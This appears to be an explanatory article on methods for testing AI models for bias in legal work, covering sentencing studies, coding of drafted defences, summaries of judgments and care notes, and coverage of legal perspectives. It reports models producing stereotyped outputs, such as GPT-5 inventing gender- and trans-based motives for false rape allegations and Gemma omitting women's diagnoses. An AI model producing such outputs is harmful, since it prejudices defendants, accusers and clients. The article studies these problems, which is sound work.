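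Random disagreement between judges can lengthen one woman's sentence and shorten another's, but a consistent bias against women accumulates across cases. Six extra months for each of 1,000 women adds up to 500 years in prison. If many courts used the same model, a defendant would also be unlikely to get a decision-maker without that bias.

The judges' average, like past judgments, includes any bias that most judges share, so a model that copies the bias will score well. Beating individual judges on this measure also isn't hard, since a program that gave everyone the average sentence for the crime would score perfectly.

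In a fair comparison of bias, models and judges would receive the same case files, instructions and range of sentences. Researchers should randomly assign each judge only one of the two matched versions of each file, since a judge who sees both will probably guess the study's purpose.

The variation measured in models also needs to be the same kind as the variation measured in judges. Running one model 100 times is like asking one judge 100 times, not 100 judges once each. Differences among judges are more like differences among the models and prompts that courts might use.

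Recruiting enough judges for such a study is hard. If their sentences for a single case have a standard deviation of 20 months, researchers need about 174 judges for each version, or 348 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-month difference. With 123 judges split between two versions, they could reliably detect only differences of about ten months or more.

Court records are easier to get, but the facts differ from case to case. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *AI and Racial Bias in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes a student project that compares models' judgments with real ones, including federal sentences for defendants of different races in New York. The project tries to account for the main legal factors, but statistical adjustment can only cover recorded facts.

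### Why studies find opposite biases

Models may copy human disparities. This would explain the longer sentences from higher courts and the extra time for Czech mothers. It could also explain the harsher treatment of White defendants in the mock trial, because the human jurors in the original experiment had the same bias.

Another possible explanation is overcorrection in training, which Törnberg suggested for his results with Black names. It could also explain why White defendants and heterosexual defendants did worse in two of the studies above, although copying from human jurors would explain the mock-trial result just as well.

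Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the same model before and after instruction training. A bias probably comes from that training if it appears only afterwards, and from the pretraining text otherwise. They could also compare prompts that name the group with prompts that only hint at it, since overcorrection should be stronger when the group is named.

A test that uses only one crime can't show whether a model is biased against a group in general, because stereotypes attach to particular crimes and roles. A model that treats White men as typical sex offenders may have a different stereotype about street robbery. An assumption that mothers are the natural carers could help a woman in a custody case but count against her in a trial for child neglect.

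The format of the question can reverse the result. The models in the mock-jury experiment convicted dentists slightly more often than landscapers when they judged one defendant at a time, but when o1 saw both versions together, it always picked the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. Rozado (2026) describes a similar effect in hiring, where models preferred women's résumés in direct comparisons with men's but rated the two groups about equally when they saw each résumé alone.

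The ICML study and JudiFair disagree about the effect of sexual orientation. LGBTQ defendants received shorter sentences in the ICML study, but in JudiFair, four of the six models whose sentences changed with orientation gave gay or bisexual defendants longer ones. The studies used different models and cases, and JudiFair gave the defendant's orientation in a separate statement unrelated to the crime. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, which makes the cause hard to identify.

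### How current the evidence is

None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. The models in JudiFair came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and many are small. The mock-jury experiment used models from 2024. The custody study used small, cheap models from 2025 and the older Llama 3.3. The results may not apply to the more capable models a law firm would buy, though people looking for free legal advice may well use cheap ones.

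JuryBench tests the newest models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it provides the weakest evidence about protected attributes because it is the least like a matched test.

Hu and colleagues found that newer models were no less biased than older ones, but the models they compared were released within about a year of each other. A DeepSeek model they tested, which reasons before it answers, did not have significantly fewer problems than the others. In JuryBench, GPT-5.5 was among the models whose verdicts depended most on how well the defendant's background suited the juror. There is little reason to assume that a newer model will be fairer, and no direct evidence yet on whether the latest ones are.

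## Testing drafted arguments and case summaries for stereotypes

A predicted prison sentence is a number, so a tester can subtract one prediction from another. To compare drafted defences or case summaries, the tester has to record which features each text contains, such as a suggestion that the accuser wants money, and count how often each appears for each identity. The result depends heavily on which features the tester chooses and how the tester defines them.

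### From drafts to counts

The tester writes versions of one prompt that differ only in the identity mentioned, then collects the same number of drafts for each version, using a new session for every draft. The tester then codes the drafts, which means labelling passages by their content. Researchers usually read some of the drafts without fixed categories and note whatever recurs (open coding). They then turn their notes into a fixed list of categories and apply it to every draft (focused coding).

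Each category needs a definition, an example that counts and a near miss that doesn't. For a financial motive, "she may be hoping for a settlement" would count and "she works in a bank" would not. The definition also has to specify whom the passage describes, because praise for someone's professional reputation has opposite effects depending on whether that person is the defendant or the accuser.

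Two people should then code all the drafts separately. Ideally, they don't know which identity each draft concerns, because a coder who expects the model to call women emotional will tend to find that it does. Someone else can first replace names, pronouns and labels with neutral words, although the remaining content will sometimes reveal the identity.

The share of labels on which the coders agree can be misleading, since two people who labelled drafts at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

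κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)),

where p(o) is the observed share of agreement and p(e) is the share expected by chance. Suppose that two coders check 100 drafts for a financial motive. Both find it in 40 drafts and neither finds it in 45, so they agree on 85%. The first coder found it in 50 drafts in total and the second in 45. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 50% of the drafts. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

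A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement. Correcting for chance matters most for rare features. If two coders each find an insult in six of 100 drafts, but only two of those drafts are the same, they agree on 92% of the drafts and kappa is only 0.29.

The tester should calculate kappa for each category, using the labels the coders assigned before they discussed their disagreements. A high kappa shows that the definitions are clear enough for two people to apply in the same way. The categories may still be poorly chosen, and two coders who overlook the same stereotype will agree with each other.

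### Ninety drafts of a rape defence

Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026), in *The biased co-counsel*, used this method on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model to act as an experienced Greek defence lawyer whose client denied a charge of rape. The client and the accuser knew each other and had both been drinking at a social gathering. The accuser reported the incident 48 hours later, and there was no immediate medical evidence of force.

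The researchers ran the prompt 90 times on the ChatGPT website without logging in. The accuser was a woman in 30 runs, a man in 30 and a transgender woman in 30. Among other things, they asked ChatGPT for ten reasons why someone might make a false or exaggerated allegation in this case. The table shows how many of the 30 drafts for each accuser contained the keywords for each motive.

| Suggested motive | Woman | Man | Transgender woman |
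|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from partner or family | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Sabotaging a career | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Financial leverage | 4 | 22 | 9 |
| Revenge | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Validating an identity or coping | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Social justice or activism | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The model also proposed different ways to attack the accuser's credibility. Changes in the accuser's account came up in 26 drafts about a transgender woman, nine about a man and five about a woman. About 80% of the drafts about a transgender woman treated her medical or psychological history as a gap in the evidence, while few of the others did. According to Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos, the model attributed the same two-day delay to regret or a relationship conflict when the accuser was a woman, to calculation when the accuser was a man, and to time spent constructing a story when the accuser was a transgender woman.

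The legal arguments, such as the burden of proof and mistake about consent, varied much less. A lawyer who checked only the law in these drafts would probably not have noticed that the model treated the accusers differently.

Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos asked GPT-5 what a client should wear in court, without stating the client's gender. GPT-5 usually wrote for a man, often recommending that he shave or tidy his beard. Some drafts suggested neutral clothing and a few covered both men and women, but none gave advice only for a woman. They call this default heteronormative, which is an odd description when the accuser is also male, since that makes it a same-sex case. The default also complicates the comparison, because the drafts about a male accuser may reflect what the model associates with accusations between two men, and not just with male accusers. A tester can separate these effects by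 stating the defendant's gender and running every combination of defendant and accuser gender.

The drafts also relied on an outdated account of consent. A 2019 reform made sex without consent a crime in Greece, even if there was no violence or threat. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos found that the model's output repeatedly reflected the stereotype that a real rape victim has injuries and is visibly distressed afterwards. The output included suggestions to check whether the accuser had gone back to her routine or used emojis in her messages. Many people freeze during an assault, so a lack of injuries is poor evidence that they consented.

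The researchers caused part of this by instructing the model to use the delay and the lack of injuries to challenge the accuser. But those instructions don't explain why the accuser's normal behaviour afterwards came up in 29 drafts about a woman, 12 about a man and 14 about a transgender woman. The researchers also don't say how many drafts misstated the law, so that finding rests on their own reading.

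### Which differences could be chance

Identity validation appeared in 22 of 30 drafts about a transgender woman and 2 of 30 about a woman. If the accuser's identity had no effect, the 24 drafts with this motive would be spread at random over the two groups. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven. The chance that exactly k of the 24 fall in one particular group is

P(k) = C(30, k) × C(30, 24 − k) / C(60, 24),

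where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding the results for k = 22, 23 and 24, and doubling the total to include splits in the other direction, gives about one in seven million.

Practical details such as locked doors and location data appeared in 15 drafts about a woman and 21 about a transgender woman. The same calculation gives a probability of 19% for this gap, so it isn't significant even without correction for multiple comparisons. The published keyword counts allow 36 comparisons between pairs of identities, and a result of 22 against 2 would easily remain significant after correcting for that many.

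Thirty drafts per identity are enough to detect only large differences. For a feature that appears in about half the drafts, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is about 36 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would require nearly 400 drafts per identity.

All these calculations use one prompt and one set of facts, so they can't show whether the pattern holds when, for example, the accuser and defendant are strangers.

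### How the method shaped the counts

Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos kept only themes that appeared in at least 70% of the drafts for a given identity, so that a few odd drafts would not influence the results. This rule selects common themes, but the test is meant to find themes that differ between identities. The rule would keep a motive that appeared in 21 drafts about each accuser, but drop one that appeared in 20 drafts about a transgender woman and in none about the other accusers, although chance would almost never produce such a gap.

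Activism, at 19 of 30, falls below the 70% threshold, yet it features prominently in the paper's conclusions. This may be because it comes from the keyword count, where the 70% rule instead required a keyword to match its theme in at least 70% of the coded passages. Reporting the count for every category, even rare ones, would avoid the problem.

The researchers chose the keywords while reading the drafts and counted them in the same drafts. They were more likely to notice and list a word that happened by chance to be more frequent in one group. This could exaggerate small differences, though it can hardly explain one as large as 22 against 2. A safer method is to choose the keywords from half of the drafts and count them in the other half. The researchers also grouped the drafts separately for each identity at first, so they knew which accuser they were reading about.

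The kappa for the main themes was 0.78, which is good, but a single figure can be high even when one category is badly defined. Professional reputation appeared in 25 drafts about a male accuser. In one place the paper describes it as a way to make the defendant look respectable, and in another as a standard for judging the accuser.

The researchers asked for ten motives for a false allegation, and a model that follows instructions will supply ten, so only the differences between identities are evidence of bias. The counts also depend on each other, because adding one motive to a list of fixed length means leaving out another. Family pressure may have been less common for transgender women partly because identity validation and activism took its place.

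The wording of the identities could also affect the drafts. Unlike "woman", "transgender woman" states a gender identity explicitly, so Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos suggest adding a version with "cis woman" to find out whether the model reacts to transgender people or to any explicit mention of gender identity. They tested only one model, which is now more than a year old, and only in English. They say they will publish all 90 drafts with their codes, which would let other researchers recode the drafts without knowing the hypothesis.

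### Stereotype or advocacy

A defence lawyer might object that none of this is bias, because a lawyer's job is to argue whatever may persuade the court. In Greece, three professional judges and four lay jurors try rape cases. If those jurors are more willing to believe that a man lied for money and that a transgender woman lied for a cause, a lawyer who ignores this may serve the client badly. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos partly agree, writing that appeals to such prejudices have often worked on lay jurors. They also suggest that the model was adapting its strategy to the jury, but this is speculation, because they didn't test a version in which only professional judges heard the case.

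The main reply to the objection is that the model received the same adversarial instructions every time, so the instructions can't explain the differences. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a cynical human lawyer given identical instructions would also change strategy depending on the accuser.

The prompt didn't mention activism, a demand for money or a disapproving family. If the accuser had asked for money, a lawyer would have good reason to suggest a financial motive, whatever the accuser's gender. Without that fact, GPT-5 suggested the motive in 22 drafts about a man and four about a woman, and gender was the only basis for the difference.

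Guessing motives from gender can also harm the client. Suppose the woman really had threatened to sue unless he paid her. One of these drafts would probably not mention that possibility, so a lawyer who took ideas from it might not look for the messages that prove the threat.

A coding scheme can account for this by recording whether each suggested motive rests on a fact in the file. An unflattering argument based on such a fact is ordinary advocacy, but one based only on the accuser's group is a stereotype, even if it might work on a jury. Some arguments fall in between. For example, the Greek prompt described the two people as social or professional acquaintances, which slightly supports a career motive.

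With this rule, a lawyer can tell which suggestions come from the case file and which come from the model's assumptions about a group. Whether a lawyer may ever exploit a jury's prejudice is a separate question of professional ethics.

### Summaries of judgments

Deroy and Maity used a simpler method in 2023, when there was little research on bias in legal summaries. Using a published list, they counted male and female words in judgments from the UK and India, in summaries written by experts, and in summaries from eight model set-ups, four of them specialised for law. Some of the percentages printed for India repeat those for the UK, apparently by mistake, so the table below uses the raw counts to show female words as a share of all gendered words.

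| Text | UK | India |
|---|---|---|
| Original judgments | 36% | 36% |
| Expert summaries | 36% | 37% |
| Model summaries | 39–42% | 40–43% |

The experts' summaries kept almost exactly the same balance of male and female words as the originals, while every model set-up shifted it slightly towards female words. Deroy and Maity call this a slight bias, but the counts can't show whether the shift helped or harmed any woman. A sentence that calls a witness hysterical adds as many female words as one that calls her reliable. The share of female words can also rise because a summary leaves out remarks about male judges and lawyers.

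Words for race were too rare to support a conclusion, with only 26 in the UK judgments and 10 in the Indian ones. The study found a clearer problem with a summariser trained on US legal documents, which mentioned the United States unusually often. One of its summaries contained an announcement of criminal charges by federal prosecutors in New York, although the study covered only UK and Indian judgments.

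### Summaries of case notes

The most careful recent test of summaries comes from social care. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used London social workers' notes about 617 older people and made a copy of each with the person's gender changed. He left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions such as a mastectomy. He also checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and that matching sentences had the same number of words, not counting words for gender.

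Four models summarised every version at six maximum lengths. Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, showed no significant differences by gender. Gemma, a small open model from Google, described men's needs more directly than women's. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex", typically about a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

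When a diagnosis appears in only one of two summaries, the model has either left it out of one or invented it in the other. To find out which, Rickman searched the original notes for 54 medical terms. He found only 18 invented terms in almost 1.6 million possible cases, so Gemma had mostly left out details about women. The overall difference was modest, with about 5% more words about physical health in the summaries for men. But a lawyer who uses such a summary to value an injury claim may not learn about the missing infection.

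Rickman's study also shows why scoring software needs to be tested. He considered three programs that rate how positive or negative a text is. One gave significantly different scores to the original notes when only the gender differed, so he rejected it. The other two passed this check, but their scores hardly correlated (0.09). A tester who scores drafts with software, or with another language model, should first run it on matched texts that a person has checked.

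Statistical significance is also a poor guide to harm in a single case. An older model, BART, used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that chance could explain. In one pair, only the woman's summary included the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". A similar line in a guardianship file could affect the outcome, so the tester should report serious individual examples alongside the averages.

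Unlike some studies, *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found very little bias in summaries. It tested models in Dutch and English, and only GPT-3.5 produced biased summaries, when the text explicitly mentioned the person's group. The models' decisions, however, generally favoured African Americans, women and younger people over 65-year-old White men. The study isn't about law, but it gives a reason not to infer fair decisions from fair summaries.

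### Police reports and charging memos

Language models can also influence a case before any lawyer sees it. Some police forces use them to draft reports from body camera audio. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, explains that the police report is often the only official account of an incident and affects detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. A stereotype in the report can therefore reach every later document that relies on it.

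*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes several ways stereotypes could enter a model's draft. A model might use "he" for a witness because of the witness's job, or repeat victim-blaming language from its training text or from an officer's statement. The paper doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

Stereotypes are hard to measure in real police reports. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that when an AI-assisted report contains biased language, the record doesn't show whether the officer or the software wrote it. A tester needs the software's first draft as well as the final report. Without the draft, the tester can only run matched recordings or transcripts through the tool, which shows how the software behaves but not what officers change.

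In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) studied memos that recommend whether to prosecute. They took 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offences and varied the suspect's name, using 15 typically Black and 15 typically White male names, along with a stated race. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, wrote more than 140,000 memos from these reports, each with a score for how strongly it favoured prosecution.

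The researchers found no significant difference between the model's scores for Black and White suspects. They estimated that the study could detect gaps as small as 0.9 to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, so it would probably have found any large effect. However, the model leaned towards prosecution for all suspects, even when the researchers had added a serious flaw to the case, such as an unconstitutional search. A matched test alone would have missed this because the lean wasn't limited to one group.

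The lean also appeared when the user was a defence lawyer. However, Pulvino and colleagues designed the defence prompts to find out what the lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, so a high score could reflect a pessimistic forecast rather than a failure to take the client's side.

The researchers had too many memos to read, about 140,000, so they counted keywords, some of which were unreliable. A memo counted as mentioning culpability if it contained "intent", but that word also appears in the name of one of the offences, possession of drugs with intent to sell. "Program" and "diversion" counted as signs of rehabilitation, but in one task the model had to choose between charges and a diversion program, so a memo that rejected diversion would count the same as one that recommended it. "Accused" counted as a sign that the model had detected a legal flaw, but it may just have referred to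 the suspect.

A tester who counts keywords should read a random sample of the matches, perhaps 100 for each category, and report how many express the theme. If false matches are equally common for every identity, they mainly make real differences harder to detect. They are a more serious problem when a researcher uses the counts to describe what the model generally argues.

### Gendered wording in law firms' own tools

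In languages with grammatical gender, a draft can favour men through its word endings. Spanish uses "abogado" for a male lawyer and "abogada" for a female one, and traditionally uses the masculine form when the person's gender is unknown. Blasi Casagran and colleagues asked three law firms how the tools they had built handled this. The global firm gave the reply about prompts described earlier. The large national firm and the smaller firm said their tools can produce text that gives both forms, known as a split option.

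This evidence comes mainly from interviews with senior staff, who have an interest in describing the tools favourably, supplemented by the firms' internal documents and public material. It shows what the firms think their tools can do, or want others to think they can do, but not how often a lawyer gets the split form without asking.

The researchers tested a commercial product, ClickUp, with eight Spanish requests for legal documents. Seven of the drafts contained masculine forms. The employment contracts used "trabajador", a male worker. Three family law documents used the masculine "abogado" for the lawyer but the neutral "cónyuge" for each spouse. The rental contract offered both "Sr." and "Sra." but matched them to the wrong forms elsewhere.

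Eight requests are too few to estimate a rate. None of them stated anyone's gender, so the masculine forms may follow the traditional rule. The test also doesn't show whether readers of such documents picture a man. A stronger test would name a female worker and a male worker in otherwise identical requests, run each many times, and count how often the contract uses the wrong form. Such errors would be hard to defend as a grammatical convention and could make it unclear whom a clause covers.

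## Finding perspectives that a draft leaves out

A content audit checks a model's documents for stereotyped or offensive material, for example by counting the stereotypes in a set of drafts. It is poor at finding what the documents leave out. A perspective is the position, interest or argument of a party or group that bears on the legal question, and coverage is the share of relevant perspectives that a document or set of documents includes. To measure coverage, the tester needs a list of perspectives from a source other than the drafts.

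### Why reading the drafts isn't enough

Suppose a model writes a memo for a Canadian province about a proposed mine on land where a First Nation has hunting rights. The memo covers permits, water quality and compensation for nearby ranchers, but never mentions the government's legal duty to consult the First Nation. Coders checking the memo for stereotypes would have no passage to label, so they would give it a perfect score despite the omission.

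Outcomes can be unequal even when the stated reasons are neutral. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, sentences differed by sexual orientation, but no explanation mentioned it. Sometimes the inequality is in which facts a document includes. Two bail memos could discuss "ties to the community" in the same polite terms, but only one might mention the defendant's steady job.

A set of drafts can be biased even when each draft is defensible. If a legal aid office uses a model to draft answers for 40 tenants facing eviction over unpaid rent, every draft might ask the court for more time to pay, which is a sensible request. But some of the tenants may have stopped paying because the landlord wouldn't fix the heating, which can be a defence in many US states. A lawyer reviewing one draft might well approve it, since there can be good reasons not to raise a defence. Only someone who compared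 all 40 drafts with the files would notice that no draft raised this one.

Keyword counts have a similar weakness, because a count of zero can come from a fair summary or from one that omits a relevant perspective. The general-purpose models that Deroy and Maity tested used no words for Black or White people in their summaries of UK judgments. A summary can safely leave out race if the judgment mentions it only to describe a witness, but if the appeal is about racial discrimination, leaving it out removes the claimant's case.

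Coders also look for what they already expect. Someone used to American criminal trials, which have only a prosecution and a defence, may see nothing wrong with a trial strategy that ignores the victim's lawyer. In Greece the victim can take part as a civil claimant. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos knew this and noticed that their drafts gave that role little space. Open coding makes the problem worse, because a perspective missing from every draft never becomes a category.

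### Building the list and scoring the drafts

The tester should write the list before reading any drafts, which would otherwise suggest what belongs on it. Statutes supply the defences and the factors that a court has to weigh. Real filings from similar cases show which arguments lawyers make in practice, and they may include briefs from outside groups. Interviews with people affected can add interests that no lawyer has raised. An invented list for eviction cases might begin like this:

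| Perspective | Where the tester found it | Cases that call for it |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord failed to make repairs | Statute | The tenant reported a defect before the rent went unpaid |
| The eviction is revenge for a complaint | Statute, past filings | The notice followed a complaint to an inspector |
| The housing authority paid its share late | Past filings | The tenant has a housing voucher |
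| A child would have to change schools | Interviews with tenants | School-age children live in the home |
| The landlord depends on the rent | Landlords' filings | The landlord is a person with one or two properties |

The last column prevents a draft from losing marks for failing to allege revenge in a case where nobody had complained. Two people with legal training should mark the cases separately, using only the files, and calculate Cohen's kappa for their agreement. Each perspective also needs a definition and an example that falls just short of it. For example, a draft that mentions a cold flat among the facts hasn't raised the repairs defence unless it explains why the cold matters legally.

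The scorers then record which of the required perspectives each draft raises, and separately note any that it misstates or mentions only to dismiss. They score human-written documents on the same cases the same way, ideally without knowing which documents the model wrote. The documents in the two sets should be similar in length, because a ten-page filing has room for more arguments than a two-page draft.

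A survey called *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with a second score, validity. Adapted to a single case, they are

coverage = (required perspectives in the draft) / (all required perspectives),

validity = (required perspectives in the draft) / (all perspectives in the draft).

If the list for a case has eight perspectives and a draft raises six points, four of them on the list, coverage is 50% (four of eight) and validity is 67% (four of six). Coverage alone would reward a model for adding every argument it could produce. The two extra points may be good ones that the list lacks, so a lawyer should read them before counting them against the draft. If the tester adds one to the list, the scorers must also check the human-written documents for it.

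An average coverage rate does not show which perspectives are missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) objects that earlier coverage studies do not discuss which topics the models included or left out. At 60% coverage, drafts could omit different perspectives each time, or they could always omit the repairs defence. The tester should therefore report a rate for each perspective. Reporting the coverage of the whole set of drafts beside the average for single drafts also helps, because ten drafts could together include everything on the list while each contains only half of it, and a client normally sees only one.

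### A perspective missing from 30 drafts

Suppose that a model writes 30 drafts and none of them raises the repairs defence. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 30 leave it out is

(1 − p)^30.

If a model mentions a perspective in 9.5% of its drafts, there is a 5% chance that 30 drafts will all omit it. So even when none of 30 drafts mentions a perspective, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 drafts.

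The calculation doesn't provide the rate at which the defence should appear, so that has to come from an outside reference, such as filings by lawyers in comparable cases. If lawyers raise the defence in 5% of such cases, a model that raised it at the same rate would still omit it from all 30 drafts 21% of the time, so its absence is weak evidence that the model raises it less often than lawyers do. If lawyers raise it in 40% of cases, the chance of 30 such omissions is less than one in four million.

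For that comparison, the 30 drafts should each concern a different case. Thirty drafts from a single prompt show how the model handles that one case, so they shouldn't be compared with a rate for lawyers across many cases. The model might raise the defence every time in some cases and never in others.

### Twelve filings and three drafts

Suppose that 40 cases call for the repairs defence. The defence appears in 12 of the human filings (30%) and in three of the model's drafts (7.5%), with one draft per case. The exact McNemar test applies because the filings and drafts concern the same cases. If the defence appears in both documents in two cases, it appears only in the human filing in ten cases and only in the model's draft in one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.2% of the time.

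The overlap affects the result only slightly here. The p-value is 0.4% if all three of the model's cases are among the lawyers' 12, and 3.5% if none are. If the filings and drafts came from different cases, Fisher's exact test would give about 2%.

Any of these results would be fairly good evidence of a gap if the tester had planned to examine only this defence. But the list has 20 perspectives, so the strictest threshold under the Holm correction is 0.05/20, or 0.25%, and none of the results would meet it. The tester could name the most important perspectives in advance or collect more cases.

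The lawyers' 30% may not be the right rate either. They left the defence out of 28 cases that called for it, perhaps for tactical reasons or for lack of time. A model that also raised it in 12 cases would match the lawyers' rate but still leave most of these tenants without the defence. The tester should report coverage of the list as well as the gap between the model and the lawyers.

### What summaries of judgments omit

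Models leave a great deal out of legal summaries. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) had eight small open models summarise 1,049 Canadian cases in which annotators had labelled the sentences that state the issues, the court's reasons and its conclusions. They used GPT-4o to split each important argument into single facts. A language model then judged whether the summary included, omitted or contradicted each fact. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary includes, and the summary's score is the average across the case's important arguments. If a case has two such arguments, and a summary includes three of the four facts in one and neither of the two facts in the other, the summary scores (0.75 + 0) / 2 = 0.375.

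The best model scored 0.73 on average. Depending on the model, summaries omitted between 28% and 47% of the facts and got only 3% to 6% wrong. Someone who checked only for false statements would have missed the omissions, which were most of the problem.

Human summaries scored 0.98, but the list of important arguments appears to come from those same summaries, so a high score is almost guaranteed. The result suggests that the scoring method works, but it doesn't prove that people include everything important.

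The important material is also hard to find. The labelled sentences make up about 8% of the judgments but two thirds of the human summaries. The models drew mainly on the beginning and end of each judgment and kept conclusions better than issues or reasons. A reader who learns that a tenant lost, but not why, can't tell whether another tenant's case is different. *MODS* (2025), a study of summaries drawn from many documents, mentions that a model given a long prompt may also lose perspectives by disregarding documents that conflict with what it learned in training.

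Elaraby and Litman's labels have no category for the losing party's arguments, so a summary could score 1 while giving only the court's side. Legal experts also disagreed about coverage when they rated a separate set of 90 summaries (kappa 0.46). The automatic score correlated at about 0.6 with the experts' average after the researchers removed the summaries on which the experts differed most. The overall gap is too large to result from scoring errors, but the score for a single summary is less reliable. The models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the larger models law firms use today may well omit less.

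### Court arguments as the reference

The arguments the parties made in court are a good starting point for a list of perspectives. Bignotti and Camassa (2024), in *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, took 17 rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court on subjects such as abortion, surrogacy and the right to die. For each ruling, they separated the arguments of the applicant, who challenged a law, the State, which usually defended it, and the Court. They then asked GPT-4 for its own position and measured how close that position was to each side's, using an embedding they had trained to place opposing arguments far apart.

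GPT-4's positions were closest to the applicants' and further from the State's. Bignotti and Camassa say that its arguments were somewhat simplistic and often left out competing values. In a case about a ban on embryo research, for instance, a memo that discusses only scientific freedom would omit the interest the ban protects.

The distances alone can't show that GPT-4 left out the State's argument, since it could have discussed the argument at length and then rejected it. Scoring each answer against a list of the State's arguments would have been a more direct test. GPT-4, which is now long out of date, also extracted the parties' arguments from the rulings. The researchers checked its work and found it mostly good, but in one case it had completely misrepresented the applicant. A tester who borrows this method should have a lawyer list the arguments.

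### Answers that assume one country's law

A model that assumes the wrong country can leave out the law that applies to the user. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". Each model answered every prompt in English and in Chinese under three sets of instructions, and a bilingual annotator recorded which country's law each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

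When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed US law and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. With no added instructions, only about 24% of the English answers assumed US law, and most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. About 51% of the Chinese answers assumed Chinese law, so the instructions made little difference in Chinese. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, showed the same pattern.

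The prompts are short phrases, and a real user would often reveal a location. But the people most likely to get the wrong law are those who don't write in the main language of the country they live in, such as a Chinese speaker with a tenancy dispute in Germany. A law firm can also instruct its tool to give one direct answer, the setting in which answers relied on US law most often.

*WildSEEK* (2026) contains a scoring rule that a legal tester could add to a checklist. When a question doesn't indicate a country, an answer fails if it treats US agencies, dollar amounts or legal concepts as universal. It passes if it prominently states that the information is specific to the US or prompts the user to check local rules.

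Test questions should be ones on which the two countries' laws differ. *Location Not Found* (2026) found that multilingual models default to US facts most strongly on topics such as government and language. In one of its examples, a model asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age answered 21. That is the legal age in both Indonesia and the US, so the answer doesn't show which country the model used.

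Labeling answers by country doesn't show whether they leave out minority or Indigenous law. Under Wang and Suresh's scheme, an answer that set out US federal law but ignored the law of the Navajo Nation, which has its own courts, would count as American. A tester whose cases involve such communities has to add their law to the list as a separate item and note which cases call for it.

A draft that cites only well-known cases may leave out the ones that help a less common kind of claimant. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that models performed best on cases from several years before the current state of the law, and that they may mishandle very old cases that still apply. These findings don't measure which cases models cite. A tester could measure that by recording the court, year and type of claimant for every case cited in the drafts, then comparing the spread with that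 in human briefs on the same files.

### Coverage research outside law

Larger studies of coverage concern public opinion. Many of them build on *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which proposed that when a question has no single correct answer, a model could present every reasonable one. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. It calls this aim "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.

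In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models' answers cover different viewpoints, using 1,208 Americans and 60 questions, many of them on politics. The participants wrote their own opinions and voted on one another's. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective.

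On average, the eight models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints. Together they covered 69%, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models had covered it. Using several models would therefore help, but would still leave out almost a third of the viewpoints. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

The test is also demanding, because an answer can mention someone's view without making that person feel well represented. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the scoring to check whether an answer contains at least one perspective that matches the person's view. This measure is closer to what a legal tester needs, because a judge wants to know whether a memo includes the tenant's argument. The tenant may feel badly represented by any memo that also includes the landlord's.

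Asking thousands of people is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried using a language model as the judge. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. But they replaced the human ratings for one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from people. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores lowers the correlation with the human ranking to about 0.26 and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. A legal tester who wants software to score coverage should check the software's scores against human scores for every model in the test.

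Research on summaries of diverse opinions has found a smaller but consistent gap. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising what Americans had written about public questions, and scored each summary from 0 to 1 for how well it represented each contributor. On tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them than for everyone else. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. The nearest legal equivalents would be summaries of hundreds of client statements in a class action or of public comments on a proposed regulation.

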